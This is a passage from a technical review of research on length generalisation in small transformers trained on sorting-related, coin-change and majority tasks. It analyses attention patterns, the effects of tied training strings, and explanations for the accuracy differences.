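Repeated numbers are difficult because their attention adds up. Suppose the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$ and $n$ copies of the next number each have a score of $a_2$. The minimum gets more attention than all the copies together only if

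$$e^{a_1} > n\,e^{a_2}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a_1 - a_2 > \log n.$$

With 20 copies, the minimum's score has to be at least 3 higher. The second layer may help create this difference, but random lists seldom contain so many copies of one small number. The two-stage models therefore handle this rare case better, but they are worse at something that matters more as lists get longer. Gatmiry and colleagues have not worked out how these models find the minimum in as much detail as they did for sorting.

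Their third task is to make change by always choosing the largest coin that fits. Given coins of 1, 5 and 12 and a target of 18, the model writes the remainders 6, 1 and 0. The models were trained on sets of eight coins and tested on larger ones. Most did not fit clearly into either of two types. Removing the second attention layer reduced accuracy by different amounts across models, and those that relied on this layer more tended to generalise better, though the link was weaker than for sorting.

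Gatmiry and colleagues conclude that simplicity alone doesn't predict which models will generalise. This is right if simpler means using fewer attention layers, because the model that uses fewer does worse on sorting and better on minimum-finding. Generalisation depends more on whether the inputs a model handles badly become common as inputs get longer. Urdshals and Urdshals found a similar problem with another measure of simplicity, based on how far the weights can move before the loss rises. By this measure, the model with a copying head and an opposing head was simpler than the one that split the range, but it did considerably worse on lists with gaps unlike those in its training data.

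The sorting results are weaker evidence against Zhou and colleagues' conjecture linking generalisation to short programs. A model that uses only one attention layer might still need a long program, because its feed-forward blocks have to select among the candidates. The conjecture also requires varied training data, but all the training lists in the main experiment had the same length.

### What training finds on majority

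Majority is a simple task for comparing a known solution with what training finds. In *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) used the standard construction, in which one head attends equally to every bit. They also trained one-layer models on strings averaging about 50 bits and tested them on strings up to about five times as long. The models without position encodings generalised best.

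*What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* (Elimadi, 2026), a self-published, unreviewed post, examines the weights that very small transformers learn in training. Most of the models have one layer, one head and a width of 1, with no position encodings, feed-forward block, layer normalisation or residual stream. A classifier reads the average of the head's outputs over all positions, whereas a GPT-2-style model has to gather the information at the last position.

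In all ten models trained with ordinary softmax attention on strings of 11 bits, each bit attended more to bits of the same value. The attention score was about 0.55 for equal bits and −0.55 for different ones, so each equal bit received about three times as much attention as each different one. Elimadi calls this "clustering" and says it is categorically different from the standard construction, in which all scores are equal.

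However, this has little effect on the answer. In a string with six 1s and five 0s, each 1 gives about 78% of its attention to 1s and each 0 gives about 29%. Averaged over all positions, 1s receive 55.7% of the attention, compared with 54.5% under uniform attention. Attention with clustering therefore still reflects which bit is more common, but slightly exaggerates its lead.

The architecture also makes this result hard to apply to other models. If clustering were strong enough that each bit attended only to copies of itself, all the counting would happen when the model averages over positions after the attention step. In the Binary Majority models that Huang and colleagues decompiled, the answer instead comes from the separator, which has no bit value to match, and uniform attention was enough to reproduce the models' behaviour.

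With the AdamW optimiser, extra width made training less reliable. Models up to width 52 were perfect on strings of 301 bits in all ten runs, but three runs fell to near chance at width 512 and six failed at width 1,024. Models trained with plain gradient descent performed at chance at width 1 and never exceeded about 95% accuracy at any width.

Elimadi also tested the effect of tied strings, which have equal numbers of 0s and 1s and so no correct answer. They were labelled 0 in the experiments. The table gives accuracy on 100-bit strings over ten runs for each kind of training data.

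| Training strings | Ties | Strings labelled 0 / 1 | Average accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 50 / 50 | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | about 61 / 39 | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| Even length, no ties | 0% | 50 / 50 | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Even length, extra ties | 30% | 50 / 50 | 54.5% | 48.5% |
| Even length, no ties, unequal labels | 0% | 35 / 65 | 95.8% | 87.5% |

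Neither even length nor unequal labels did harm without ties, which is good evidence that ties are the cause. Elimadi doesn't explain why the odd-length models average only 95.5% here after scoring 100% on strings of 301 bits. Ties in the test data are a possible reason, since about 8% of random 100-bit strings are tied but no 301-bit string can be.

Elimadi argues that ties, which make up about 22% of 12-bit strings, prevent clustering from forming because they give training no consistent direction. But a badly placed threshold could explain much of the drop in accuracy. In strings of this length, the smallest majority of 1s is seven, or 58.3%. A model that answers 1 only when the share of 1s exceeds 54.2%, halfway between a tie and this majority, gets every training string right. On 100-bit strings, it is wrong whenever there are 51 to 54 ones. About 28% of random strings fall in this range,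 so the model's accuracy would be 72%, close to the 70.9% in the table. The models trained with extra ties did worse, scoring about as well as a model that always answers 0.
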